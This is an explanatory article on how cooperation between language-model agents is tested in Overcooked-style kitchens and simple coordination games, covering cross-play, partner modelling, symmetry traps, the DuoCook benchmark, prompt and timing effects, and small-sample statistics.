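The difficulty of a cross-play test depends on the partners in it. If every agent was trained for the same reward, they may all cook in much the same way, which would make the test easier.

Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), the method from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, creates more varied partners by giving each one a private reward:

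$$r_w = w_1 e_1 + w_2 e_2 + \dots + w_m e_m$$

Here $e_k$ counts an event, such as picking up an onion or a plate, and $w_k$ is the reward or penalty this partner gets each time the event happens. The partner trains to maximize this private reward while its teammate trains to serve soup. A partner with a negative weight on onions learns to leave them to the other cook. Different weights produce different partners, whose odd but purposeful behavior is more realistic than random movement. The final HSP agent learns by playing with these partners, and researchers can build similar ones for testing.

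In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026) tested agents with 12 partners of this general kind. All 12 earned 20 points for delivering a dish, 20 for grilling meat and 10 for taking meat, so that they remained competent. They were divided into three groups of four, and each group covered every combination of two preferences. In one group, for example, one partner liked plating, one liked washing, one liked both and one liked neither.

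### ProAgent's 36 pairings

The language-model cook in *ProAgent* predicts what its teammate intends to do, chooses its own job to fit, and then checks the prediction against what the teammate did. If the prediction was wrong, the program corrects the belief stored in its memory. The 2023 experiments paired ProAgent and five kinds of trained agent with one another, in 36 pairings. ProAgent did better with AI teammates than all five did, and with models of human players its average was more than 10% above that of the best earlier method.

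That lead didn't carry over to the partners with preferences. Goel and colleagues ran ProAgent in three layouts with each of their three groups, and in all nine settings it scored below the better of two newer trained agents, GAMMA and TALENTS. ProAgent did no better with a newer language model, averaging 269 points over the nine settings with GPT-4o and 256 with GPT-5.2. The game and the trained rivals had changed as well as the partners, so the result can't be attributed to the partners alone, but it does show that a good cross-play result in one collection of agents guarantees little in another.

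### Five models that each had a convention

Hayler and colleagues tested two kinds of language-model agent. A text agent reads the situation and chooses one action at a time. A code agent writes a complete program for both players before the game starts. In the prompts, the researchers explained cross-play and told the models to aim for a high score with unfamiliar partners.

Five models each wrote six programs for Cat & Dog, and every pairing in the cross-play tables ran for 100 episodes.

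| Model | Program with itself | Two programs by the same model | With other models' programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| **Average** | **9.75** | **2.41** | **−0.51** |

Removing the wall would have earned 5 points in every column. The programs mostly relied on the light instead, and with strangers they scored slightly worse than if Alice had ended the game at once for 1 point. The middle column is based on only three pairs of programs per model, so Claude's −7.50 is a rough figure. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were consistent from one program to the next, which raised their scores with programs from the same model but led to the two worst scores with strangers.

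The models often chose a meaning for the light by ordering the animals and the light's two states, then matching them up. Some used the orders "cat, dog" and "on, off", which pairs the cat with on. Others treated off as 0 and on as 1, which pairs the cat with off. Alphabetical order is no more reliable, since in German the dog (*Hund*) comes before the cat (*Katze*).

Another of the nine games resembles the driving tests. Two agents start at opposite ends of a tunnel with a stretch that only one can occupy at a time, and they lose a point for every step until they swap ends. Hayler and colleagues based it on a video of two Waymo cars that each waited for the other. The code agents averaged −11.5 with themselves and −21.8 with other models' programs.

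Text agents did much better in the tunnel. GPT-5.2 averaged −8.9 and Grok 4.1 Fast −5.6 when each played with a copy, probably because an agent that chooses one move at a time can see that it is stuck and try something else. But in Cat & Dog, where there is no second try, even a copy was an unreliable partner. GPT-5.2 averaged 4.50 and Grok −0.75. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall in about 5% of cases, down from about 75%. It turned the light on no matter which animal it saw, so the light carried no information. The model seems to have acted as if it had a natural convention, though it had none.

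Results from later models are inconclusive. Claude Opus 5 removed the wall 74% of the time with the most reasoning allowed, but never with the least. With the most reasoning, Grok 4.5 removed it 49% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 11%.

A short instruction almost completely solved Cat & Dog. It told the agents to reject any plan that depends on an arbitrary convention, meaning one that could be swapped for an equally good alternative. Text agents from four models then scored exactly 5 in all 16 pairings, though each pairing played only five games. The same instruction lowered scores in a ten-round version, where partners can build up a convention from experience. GPT-5.2's score with a copy of itself fell from 82.7 to 50, and Grok's from 95.8 to 50, because they took the safe option in every round. A 400-step kitchen game is closer to the ten-round version, so an equally cautious cook might never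 learn its partner's habits.

### How far ahead should a cook think?

When an agent and its partner make the same kind of prediction about each other, the two predictions can cancel out. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested agents that reason about their partner to different depths. A depth-0 agent makes no prediction and treats its partner as part of the environment. A depth-1 agent assumes that its partner is at depth 0, and a depth-2 agent assumes that its partner is at depth 1.

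In the simplest test, two players repeatedly choose A or B, and each score 5 points when their choices differ. Each remembers only the other's last choice. Both have just chosen A, so they scored nothing.

- At depth 0, each sees that the other chose A and switches to B. They clash again, switch back, and go on like that.
- At depth 1, each expects the other to switch and therefore stays with A. They clash forever.
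- If one is at depth 0 and the other at depth 1, the first switches and the second stays. They score 5 points in every round.
- A depth-2 agent expects its partner to stay and therefore switches, exactly as a depth-0 agent would.

The experiments used the open model Llama 3.3 70B. In the Overcooked test, two cooks had up to 100 steps to deliver onion soup in a small symmetrical kitchen, and a failed run counted as 100 steps. Where two figures are given, they come from runs with the cooks' starting positions swapped.

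| Depths of the two agents | Points in the A/B game (maximum 75) | Steps to deliver soup |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 100.0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 96.4 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 83.5 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 95.0 / 99.1 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 44.2 / 43.8 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 48.9 / 51.0 |

Mu and colleagues conclude that partners need depths that differ by one. But in the A/B game, the agents only need to have one move and the other stay, and a coin toss could also arrange that. The effect also weakened when they added a third option and made the model's choices more random. Two depth-0 agents then scored 40.5 instead of 0, and a depth-1 agent with a depth-2 partner scored 46.5 instead of 75.

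Their adaptive agent simulates all three kinds of partner and tracks which one has best predicted the real partner's moves. One version always uses the best predictor so far. It scored at least 70 out of 75 points with every fixed-depth partner, but 0 with a copy of itself, because both copies changed their predictions at the same time. A second version picks a predictor at random, giving more weight to those with fewer mistakes, and two copies of it scored 68. Adapting to a partner, like predicting one, can therefore fail when both agents do it in the same way.

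With a mixture of partners in the kitchen task, the two adaptive agents averaged 48.1 and 49.2 steps, while the fixed-depth agents averaged 56 to 65. An ordinary agent trained with the population-based method from 2019 did just as well as the adaptive agents, averaging 49.1.

### Knowing what the partner is doing, and acting on it

Correctly predicting what a partner will do helps only if the agent changes its own plan in response. In cooking tasks, language-model agents usually commit to a job that takes several steps, such as chopping, and they may finish it even after their partner has started the same job.

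The agent that Goel and colleagues built keeps a probability for each job its partner might be doing and updates it from the partner's visible moves. If $b(\psi)$ is the current probability of job $\psi$, and $P(a \mid \psi)$ is the chance that a cook doing that job would make move $a$, then

$$b_{\text{new}}(\psi) \propto b(\psi)\,P(a \mid \psi)$$

Suppose the agent assigns an 80% probability to its partner chopping and 20% to its partner plating. The partner then steps towards the plates, which it would do with probability 0.1 if it were chopping and 0.6 if it were plating. Multiplying each prior probability by the probability of the step gives weights of 0.08 for chopping and 0.12 for plating, so the probability of chopping falls to 40%.

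Before making that update, the program checks how unlikely the move was under the existing estimate. If the move was very unlikely and the estimate had been stable and confident, the agent drops its current job and gets a new plan from the language model. A short waiting period stops the agent from replanning again immediately.

In the open kitchen, this agent identified its partner's job correctly 79% of the time, and ProAgent 78%. But even when ProAgent was right, it chose or continued an unsuitable job in 41% of decisions, compared with 20% for the new agent. People had decided beforehand which jobs suited each other, so this measure shares the weakness of other process measures, but the gap is large. Rewards roughly doubled with two of the three partner groups. With the group whose members varied in their preference for plating and washing, the score rose from 732 to 1,533.

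An agent that replanned every ten steps did about as well there, scoring 1,490, but it interrupted its work 43 times per episode instead of twice. Each interruption requires another call to the language model.

The best trained agent still beat the new agent in seven of the nine settings, once by only three points. In Forced Coordination, where neither cook can do the task alone, the new agent never averaged more than 45. Goel and colleagues blame the language model's planning. Tracking its partner's job doesn't help the agent if it doesn't know what to do in its own half of the kitchen.

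### When the partner is too similar

In the examples so far, copies have coordinated more easily because they may share a convention. But copies can also fail because they make the same choices, as the nine agents that all sent their requests to site A did. After a clash, two copies may both change their plans in the same way and clash again, which *Theory of Scene* calls the symmetry trap.

The paper isolates this question in a game with eight balls on a table. Two agents choose a ball at the same moment, without talking, and have ten steps to clear the table. In one setting, they collect a ball only if exactly one of them reaches for it. In another, both have to reach for the same ball to collect it. A third setting mixes the two rules.

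Two agents that choose with the same probabilities can't avoid clashes entirely. If they pick ball $k$ with probability $p_k$, the chance that both pick the same one is

$$p_1^2 + p_2^2 + \dots + p_K^2 \ge \frac{1}{K}$$

With eight balls, they clash at least one time in eight. Clearing the table in the minimum of four steps means choosing different balls with eight, six, four and then two left, and the chance of that is at most

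$$\frac{7}{8}\times\frac{5}{6}\times\frac{3}{4}\times\frac{1}{2} \approx 0.27$$

Ten steps allow for a few clashes, but real agents do worse than this limit because they tend to go for the same obvious ball instead of choosing evenly.

The main experiments used one open model, Qwen3.5-35B, with different instructions. A plain agent picked whatever action looked most useful, and a predicting agent first guessed what its partner would do. The table gives the success rate over all three settings.

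| | Plain partner | Predicting partner |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 64.7% | 89.1% |
| Predicting agent | 80.7% | 71.1% |

This is the reverse of the Cat & Dog table, since the two lowest scores are on the diagonal, where each agent is paired with a copy of itself. (The other two scores differ because the agents swap places.) Testing these agents only with copies would make them look worse at cooperating than they are with a different partner.

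As a remedy, *Theory of Scene* gives each agent a public label, such as Leader or Follower, and instructions for using it. The agents work out which balls they must share and which they must divide, put them in order, and use their labels to determine who takes which. Success rose to 99.6%. The method depends on the single bit of information in the labels. When the agents had identical descriptions and there was no randomness in the model's choices, the same instructions succeeded in only 0.7% of episodes in which the agents had to divide the balls.

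An agent following these instructions also succeeded in at least 97% of episodes when paired with a plain partner, a predicting partner or a partner running on another model. However, the two agents still had opposite labels in these tests, and no one assigns labels to two cars that meet at a junction.

Copies of the plain agent had been agreeing on whichever ball was listed first. Both copies normally saw the balls in the same order. When the researchers reversed the list for one of them, their success at dividing the balls rose from 40.7% to 94.7%, and their success at choosing the same ball fell from 96.7% to zero. Two robots with their own cameras could not coordinate this way, because they would have no shared list.

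*Theory of Scene* tests pairs of agents in an open kitchen, which is the Collab-Overcooked kitchen without the division between the cooks or the action for making requests. Each pair is scored by the number of dishes it serves in 50 steps. Across the six levels, two plain agents served an average of 2.41 dishes, two using ProAgent's style of reasoning served 3.08, and two with the label-based instructions, as Chef and Assistant, served 3.67. The label-based pair clearly outscored the plain pair on the easiest level (6.47 dishes to 4.93) but only slightly on the hardest (1.20 to 1.07). Both agents in each pair used the same model and style of reasoning, so the kitchen scores don't show how well any of them would work with an unfamiliar partner.

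### And with people?

None of these four 2026 studies paired an agent with a person in the cooking task. Goel and colleagues leave human partners to later work, and ProAgent's results came from models of people. Results with simulated people can overstate or understate how well an agent works with real ones. In 2019, the advantage of human-aware agents shrank when real people replaced the simulated partner.

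The closest recent evidence comes from a card game in Hayler and colleagues' collection. One player knows which of the other's cards is the target and gives a hint by showing one of their own. Suppose the guesser holds a red card and a blue one, the target is blue, and the hinter holds a red card and a green one. Most people would show green, because a hinter who meant red would have shown red. Language-model text agents also played this way and matched people's scores from an earlier study. Code agents did badly because they relied on sorting the cards or counting positions instead.

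That is encouraging for text agents, which may have learned how people hint from human writing. But the models were playing with one another, and a single hint is much simpler than sharing a kitchen for 400 steps with someone who changes their mind.

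## What else moves the score besides teamwork?

A kitchen score can change for reasons unrelated to how well the cooks work together. A cook might mistake a counter for a stove, misunderstand a rule, or think for so long that an order expires. In DuoCook, published in October 2026, Jiao and colleagues measured some of these causes and deliberately changed others.

The benchmark has 20 kitchens. Five are basic, and in another four the players have to share boards or pots. Eight have counters or sections of floor that move back and forth, and four of those also have shared equipment. In the last three, a counter separates the players, so they have to pass ingredients or plates across it. Each episode has four orders, so each model gets 80 in total. The same model controls all the players, with a separate call for each. In each call, it receives a view of the kitchen from above with a labelled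 grid, then chooses an action and a target cell.

| Controller | Orders completed (of 80) | Kitchens with a correct delivery (of 20) | Valid commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-astra | 28 (35%) | 18 | 84.7% |
| muse-spark-1.3 | 23 (29%) | 16 | 75.6% |
| Scripted policy | 17 (21%) | 14 | – |
| qwen3.8-27b | 10 (13%) | 8 | 55.1% |
| claude-opus-5 | 7 (9%) | 5 | 70.6% |
| gemini-3.5-flash-lite | 6 (8%) | 6 | 49.7% |

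Much of gpt-6-astra's lead over the scripted policy comes from one weakness in the script. The script has the location of every station and follows a fixed list of priorities, with passing things over a counter at the bottom. In the three divided kitchens, the script completed 1 of 12 orders and gpt-6-astra completed 7. In the other 17 kitchens, the script completed 16 of 68 orders and gpt-6-astra completed 21. The divided kitchens therefore account for six of the 11 orders in the model's lead.

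### Pointing at the right square

A command counts as valid if the action is possible and the target is the correct station or a cell next to it. The share of invalid commands ranged from 15% for gpt-6-astra to 50% for gemini-3.5-flash-lite. If each attempt were independent, gpt-6-astra would need an average of about 1.2 attempts to produce a valid command, and gemini-3.5-flash-lite would need two.

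Bad aim doesn't fully explain the low scores. claude-opus-5 aimed much better than qwen3.8-27b but completed fewer orders. The simulation pauses while a model chooses again, so a rejected command may use little game time, whereas a valid but useless one can waste time by sending a player across the kitchen. The measure also combines two kinds of mistake, misreading the picture and choosing an impossible action. Jiao and colleagues didn't test the models without images, so they can't tell how much of the score depends on vision.

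VS-Bench, which tested 2025 models, shows a similar mismatch. Xu and colleagues asked 15 models to name the contents of every square in a small Overcooked kitchen. Qwen2.5-VL-72B was the most accurate, with 72.9% correct, but it scored slightly below random play in the game. gemini-2.5-pro had the best game score, though it named only 54.5% correctly.

### A notebook and a shorter prompt

In the main DuoCook test, the two players share a notebook. Each time a player makes a decision, it can also record what it has seen and where, and both players can read the notes in later calls. Nobody checks whether the notes are true, and old ones fade.

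Jiao and colleagues ran every kitchen again without the shared notebook. With it, claude-opus-5 went from 3 completed orders to 7, muse-spark-1.3 from 19 to 23, and qwen3.8-27b from 9 to 10, but gpt-6-astra fell from 31 to 28 and gemini-3.5-flash-lite from 10 to 6. Together, the five models completed 74 orders with the notebook and 72 without it, and none of the individual differences was statistically significant. Two of the weaker models also aimed worse when they had notes to keep, by 8.6 and 10.1 percentage points. Keeping the notebook may have been an extra task for some models rather than an aid to teamwork.

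The second test cut the instructions from about 3,600 words to 440, with the images unchanged and the notebook off. gpt-6-astra dropped from 31 orders to 21 and gemini-3.5-flash-lite from 10 to 3, while the other three models changed by at most one order. The shorter prompt kept the recipes and the rule for earning points but left out the station descriptions, the strategy advice and the information about what the partner was doing. Only the partner information is directly about coordination, and because all three were removed together, we can't tell which one mattered. The two models whose scores dropped also aimed worse with the short prompt, which suggests that the station descriptions had been helping them find things.

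Prompts matter in the original Overcooked-AI layouts too. *LangMARL* (Yao, Da and colleagues, 2026) compared eight ways of prompting the same model. In Forced Coordination, the average reward ranged from 62.1 to 148.9, a difference of more than four soups. The highest-scoring method has a language model review whole games and write separate advice for each cook, so some of its gain may come from better teamwork. But a researcher who gave two models different prompts could easily mistake a gap of that size for a difference between the models.

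Part of a prompt just explains the rules. The Overcooked instructions in *ToM2Vec* (2026) state that a player must face a pot before using it and can hold only one item. A model without this information will fail to use the pot, no matter how well it understands its partner.

### What is left for teamwork in DuoCook?

Two calls to the same model still need some coordination. Each call includes what the player's partner is doing, the cell it is heading for and the stations it has claimed, but not where it is standing or what it is holding. The two calls therefore have to avoid choosing the same board and, in the divided kitchens, get an onion from one side to the other.

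gpt-6-astra's 7 orders out of 12 in the divided kitchens are the clearest evidence that it managed this, since neither player could have finished a dish alone. Its completion rate there was 58%, compared with 31% in the other kitchens. If coordination had been its main difficulty, the kitchens that require handovers should have been the hardest. Twelve orders in three kitchens are too few to settle the matter, and those kitchens may have been easier in other ways.

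Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that they measure outcomes and valid commands but don't directly measure how well the agents coordinate. *SyncPlan* (2026) measures coordination more directly in its own Overcooked tests, using the share of actions that end in deadlock. The same measure in DuoCook would help show whether the players got in each other's way or just did the wrong jobs.

### Who does the walking?

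DuoCook's game engine finds the route to each target and replans if the floor moves, whereas in VS-Bench the model chooses every step. gpt-4.1 earned no points in its ten Overcooked episodes in VS-Bench. In Agashe and colleagues' tests, two copies of the older GPT-4 served 11 soups in 400 steps in Cramped Room, or about 1.4 per 50 steps.

GPT-4's higher score probably doesn't mean it was better at cooking, since ordinary code handled its movement. The two tests also differ in their prompts and use of images, so the skill layer alone can't explain the gap. To measure the skill layer's effect, researchers would have to test one model in the same kitchen with and without the route finder.

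### Points for a soup that nobody gets

In VS-Bench's 50-step episodes, Xu and colleagues award 2 points for each onion put in a pot, 2 for picking up a dish once there are onions in a pot, 2 for putting the finished soup in the dish and 10 for delivering it. A delivered three-onion soup therefore earns 20 points, 10 of them for the steps before delivery.

They then rescale the return $G$ so that random play scores 0 and optimal play scores 100. Random play earns 0.2 points on average, and an optimal pair delivers two soups for 40, so

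$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{G - 0.2}{40 - 0.2}$$

Suppose one cook puts three onions in the pot, fetches a dish and fills it, and then stands still until time runs out. The other cook does nothing. The team has earned 6 + 2 + 2 = 10 points, and its score is

$$100 \times \frac{10 - 0.2}{39.8} \approx 24.6$$

That is higher than any of the 15 models scored in the main results, although the team has served nothing and only one cook has worked. The best model, gemini-2.5-pro, scored 17.1, or 7.0 points per episode. It almost certainly never delivered a soup. Its ten returns had a standard deviation of 2.2, and one episode worth 20 points would have raised the standard deviation to at least 4.5.

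Partial rewards are useful because the best model would have tied with the worst on zero if only deliveries counted. But they make the score measure how far the cooks got with their first soup rather than how many soups they delivered. A score of −0.5 can also mislead, because it looks worse than random play. It means the team earned nothing, but random play earns on average only the equivalent of one onion in a pot every ten episodes.

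### When the kitchen doesn't wait

DuoCook and most of the other kitchen tests pause the game while a model thinks. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025), Overcooked instead advances one step each time the model has produced a set number of tokens. If the model hasn't chosen an action by then, its cook stands idle. The partner is a simple script that carries onions to a pot or a counter. A score of 1 equals the highest return in any run, which is worth two served soups. The table shows averages over 32 runs at medium difficulty.

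| Tokens per kitchen step | DeepSeek-R1, planning at length | DeepSeek-V3, answering quickly | Both running in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| 16,000 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| 8,000 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| 4,000 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.71 |

DeepSeek-R1's score fell from perfect to almost zero when the kitchen's speed doubled, from 16,000 tokens per step to 8,000, even though the model, kitchen and partner stayed the same. In the last column, the fast model can read the slow one's unfinished reasoning, which let the cook act in time without giving up the planning.

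Wen and colleagues also ran the game in real time and found the same pattern, with scores of 0.00, 0.57 and 0.89. But each kitchen step lasted six minutes, compared with a quarter of a second in the kitchen from *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (2025), where the beef burns if nobody takes it off in time.

*CoWork-X* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) built on that faster kitchen. Two agents made burgers for 500 steps, earning 20 points for each order and 5 for each intermediate step, and losing 10 for each failed order. Three older methods, in which Gemini 3 Pro made decisions during play, scored 12.5, 3.5 and −58.0 at ten episodes. In CoWork-X, the same model writes a program between episodes, and the agents follow it without calling the model during play. This method scored 52.0 at ten episodes and 96.3 at 30.

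Speed explains only part of that gap. CoWork-X could revise its program after every episode, while the other methods started each one afresh, so practice could account for much of the difference. A CoWork-X episode took 2.6 seconds, but it would have taken 125 seconds at a quarter of a second per step, so the kitchen can't have been running at its original pace.

*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison, testing models on the same six single-player games, including Snake and Tetris, with the clock stopped and with it running. With the games paused, GPT-6.1-sol beat a faster model called Jev in five of the six. With the games running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51. GPT-6.1-sol took about 19 seconds per response, equivalent to about 76 steps in the quarter-second kitchen.

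Time pressure may matter less in other kinds of task. *ROAR* (2026) tested its own shooter games, a building environment and a cooking environment under the same clocks and found clear differences in how sensitive they were to it. A cook who has to wait for soup anyway has time to think. Some collaborative tests now offer both clocks. In *GPTNT* (2026), where agents work together to defuse a bomb, every word a model writes normally uses up time on the bomb's timer, but researchers can also stop the timer while the models write. *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) has a cooking simulator in which an assistant advises a simulated user, who continues with earlier plans until the advice arrives. It compares the assistant's real delay with a short fixed one.

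### Seven out of ten

Many of these results come from ten runs or fewer. Suppose a team succeeds in seven runs out of ten. The standard error of its success rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{10}} \approx 0.145$$

or about 14 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval suited to small samples runs from about 40% to 89%, so the team might fail more often than it succeeds or might hardly ever fail. With 70 successes in 100 runs, the interval shrinks to between 60% and 78%.

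Comparing two teams is harder still, because both results are uncertain. If two equally good teams each succeed 60% of the time and play ten runs each, their measured success rates will differ by 20 percentage points or more about half the time.

DuoCook spreads its episodes over 20 kitchens but runs each model only once in each, so it can't show how much a model's result would change on a second try. The notebook test compares the same kitchens with and without notes, which at least removes differences between kitchens. claude-opus-5 did better in four kitchens, worse in none and the same in 16. If the notebook had no effect, all four changes would still go the same way with probability

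$$2 \times 0.5^4 = 0.125$$

Chance alone would produce that result one time in eight, which is too often to rule out luck. *SyncPlan* extends pairing to random events. All methods face the same sequence of events in their first run, and likewise in each later run, so no method gets easier events than the others.

### When everyone passes

A benchmark stops being useful for comparing systems once they all succeed. Suppose one team succeeds 97% of the time and another 99%, so the first fails three times as often. In 20 runs, the first team has a 54% chance of a perfect record and the second an 82% chance. The test will often show a tie, and when it doesn't, a single chance failure may decide which team ranks higher.

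When teams score alike, researchers can use harder tasks or a finer score, such as the dish counts in *Theory of Scene*. A finer score shows the differences between teams again, but it measures how quickly a team cooks rather than whether it can cook at all.

A test that is too hard also hides differences in teamwork. In DuoCook's main condition, 47 of the 100 model episodes ended without a correct delivery. Some of those teams may have worked together well until one bad command ruined the dish, and others may never have started, but they all completed zero orders.

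### Finding the cause of a failure

To find out whether a failed team has a teamwork problem, researchers can replace one part of the test with a version that works and see whether the score recovers.

The first substitution replaces one agent with a perfect partner, approximated by a program that has the location of everything and adapts to whatever the other agent does. If two agents complete 40% of their orders together but each completes 90% with the program, both can do their own jobs and the problem is how they work together. If one of them still completes only 40% with the program, the problem is that agent's own ability. This test works best in a divided kitchen, since elsewhere a perfect partner could cook everything alone and give any agent a high score.

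Giving the agents full information tests whether they have trouble reading the picture. In DuoCook, this would mean adding the station locations, the contents of the pots and the partner's position to the text. A large improvement would point to such trouble. If the added text covers only what the partner is doing and holding, an improvement would instead suggest that the agents had been losing track of each other.

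Researchers can also give the team a plan that says which jobs each player should do and in what order. If a team that failed before now succeeds, it can carry out a plan but either couldn't agree on one or couldn't think of a good one. To tell which, researchers could have one agent make the plan and control both players. If the team still fails with a correct plan, its problem is execution, as it mostly was for GPT-5 in *ParaCook*.

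The gains from these tests don't simply add up. Suppose a dish succeeds only if the players read the kitchen correctly, which happens 60% of the time, and divide the work sensibly, which happens 50% of the time. If the two are independent, the team succeeds 30% of the time. Full information alone raises that to 50%, and a fixed plan alone raises it to 60%, for gains of 20 and 30 points. Both together raise it to 100%, a gain of 70 points. A team with several serious problems may hardly improve when researchers fix just one, so they need to test the substitutions together as well as separately.
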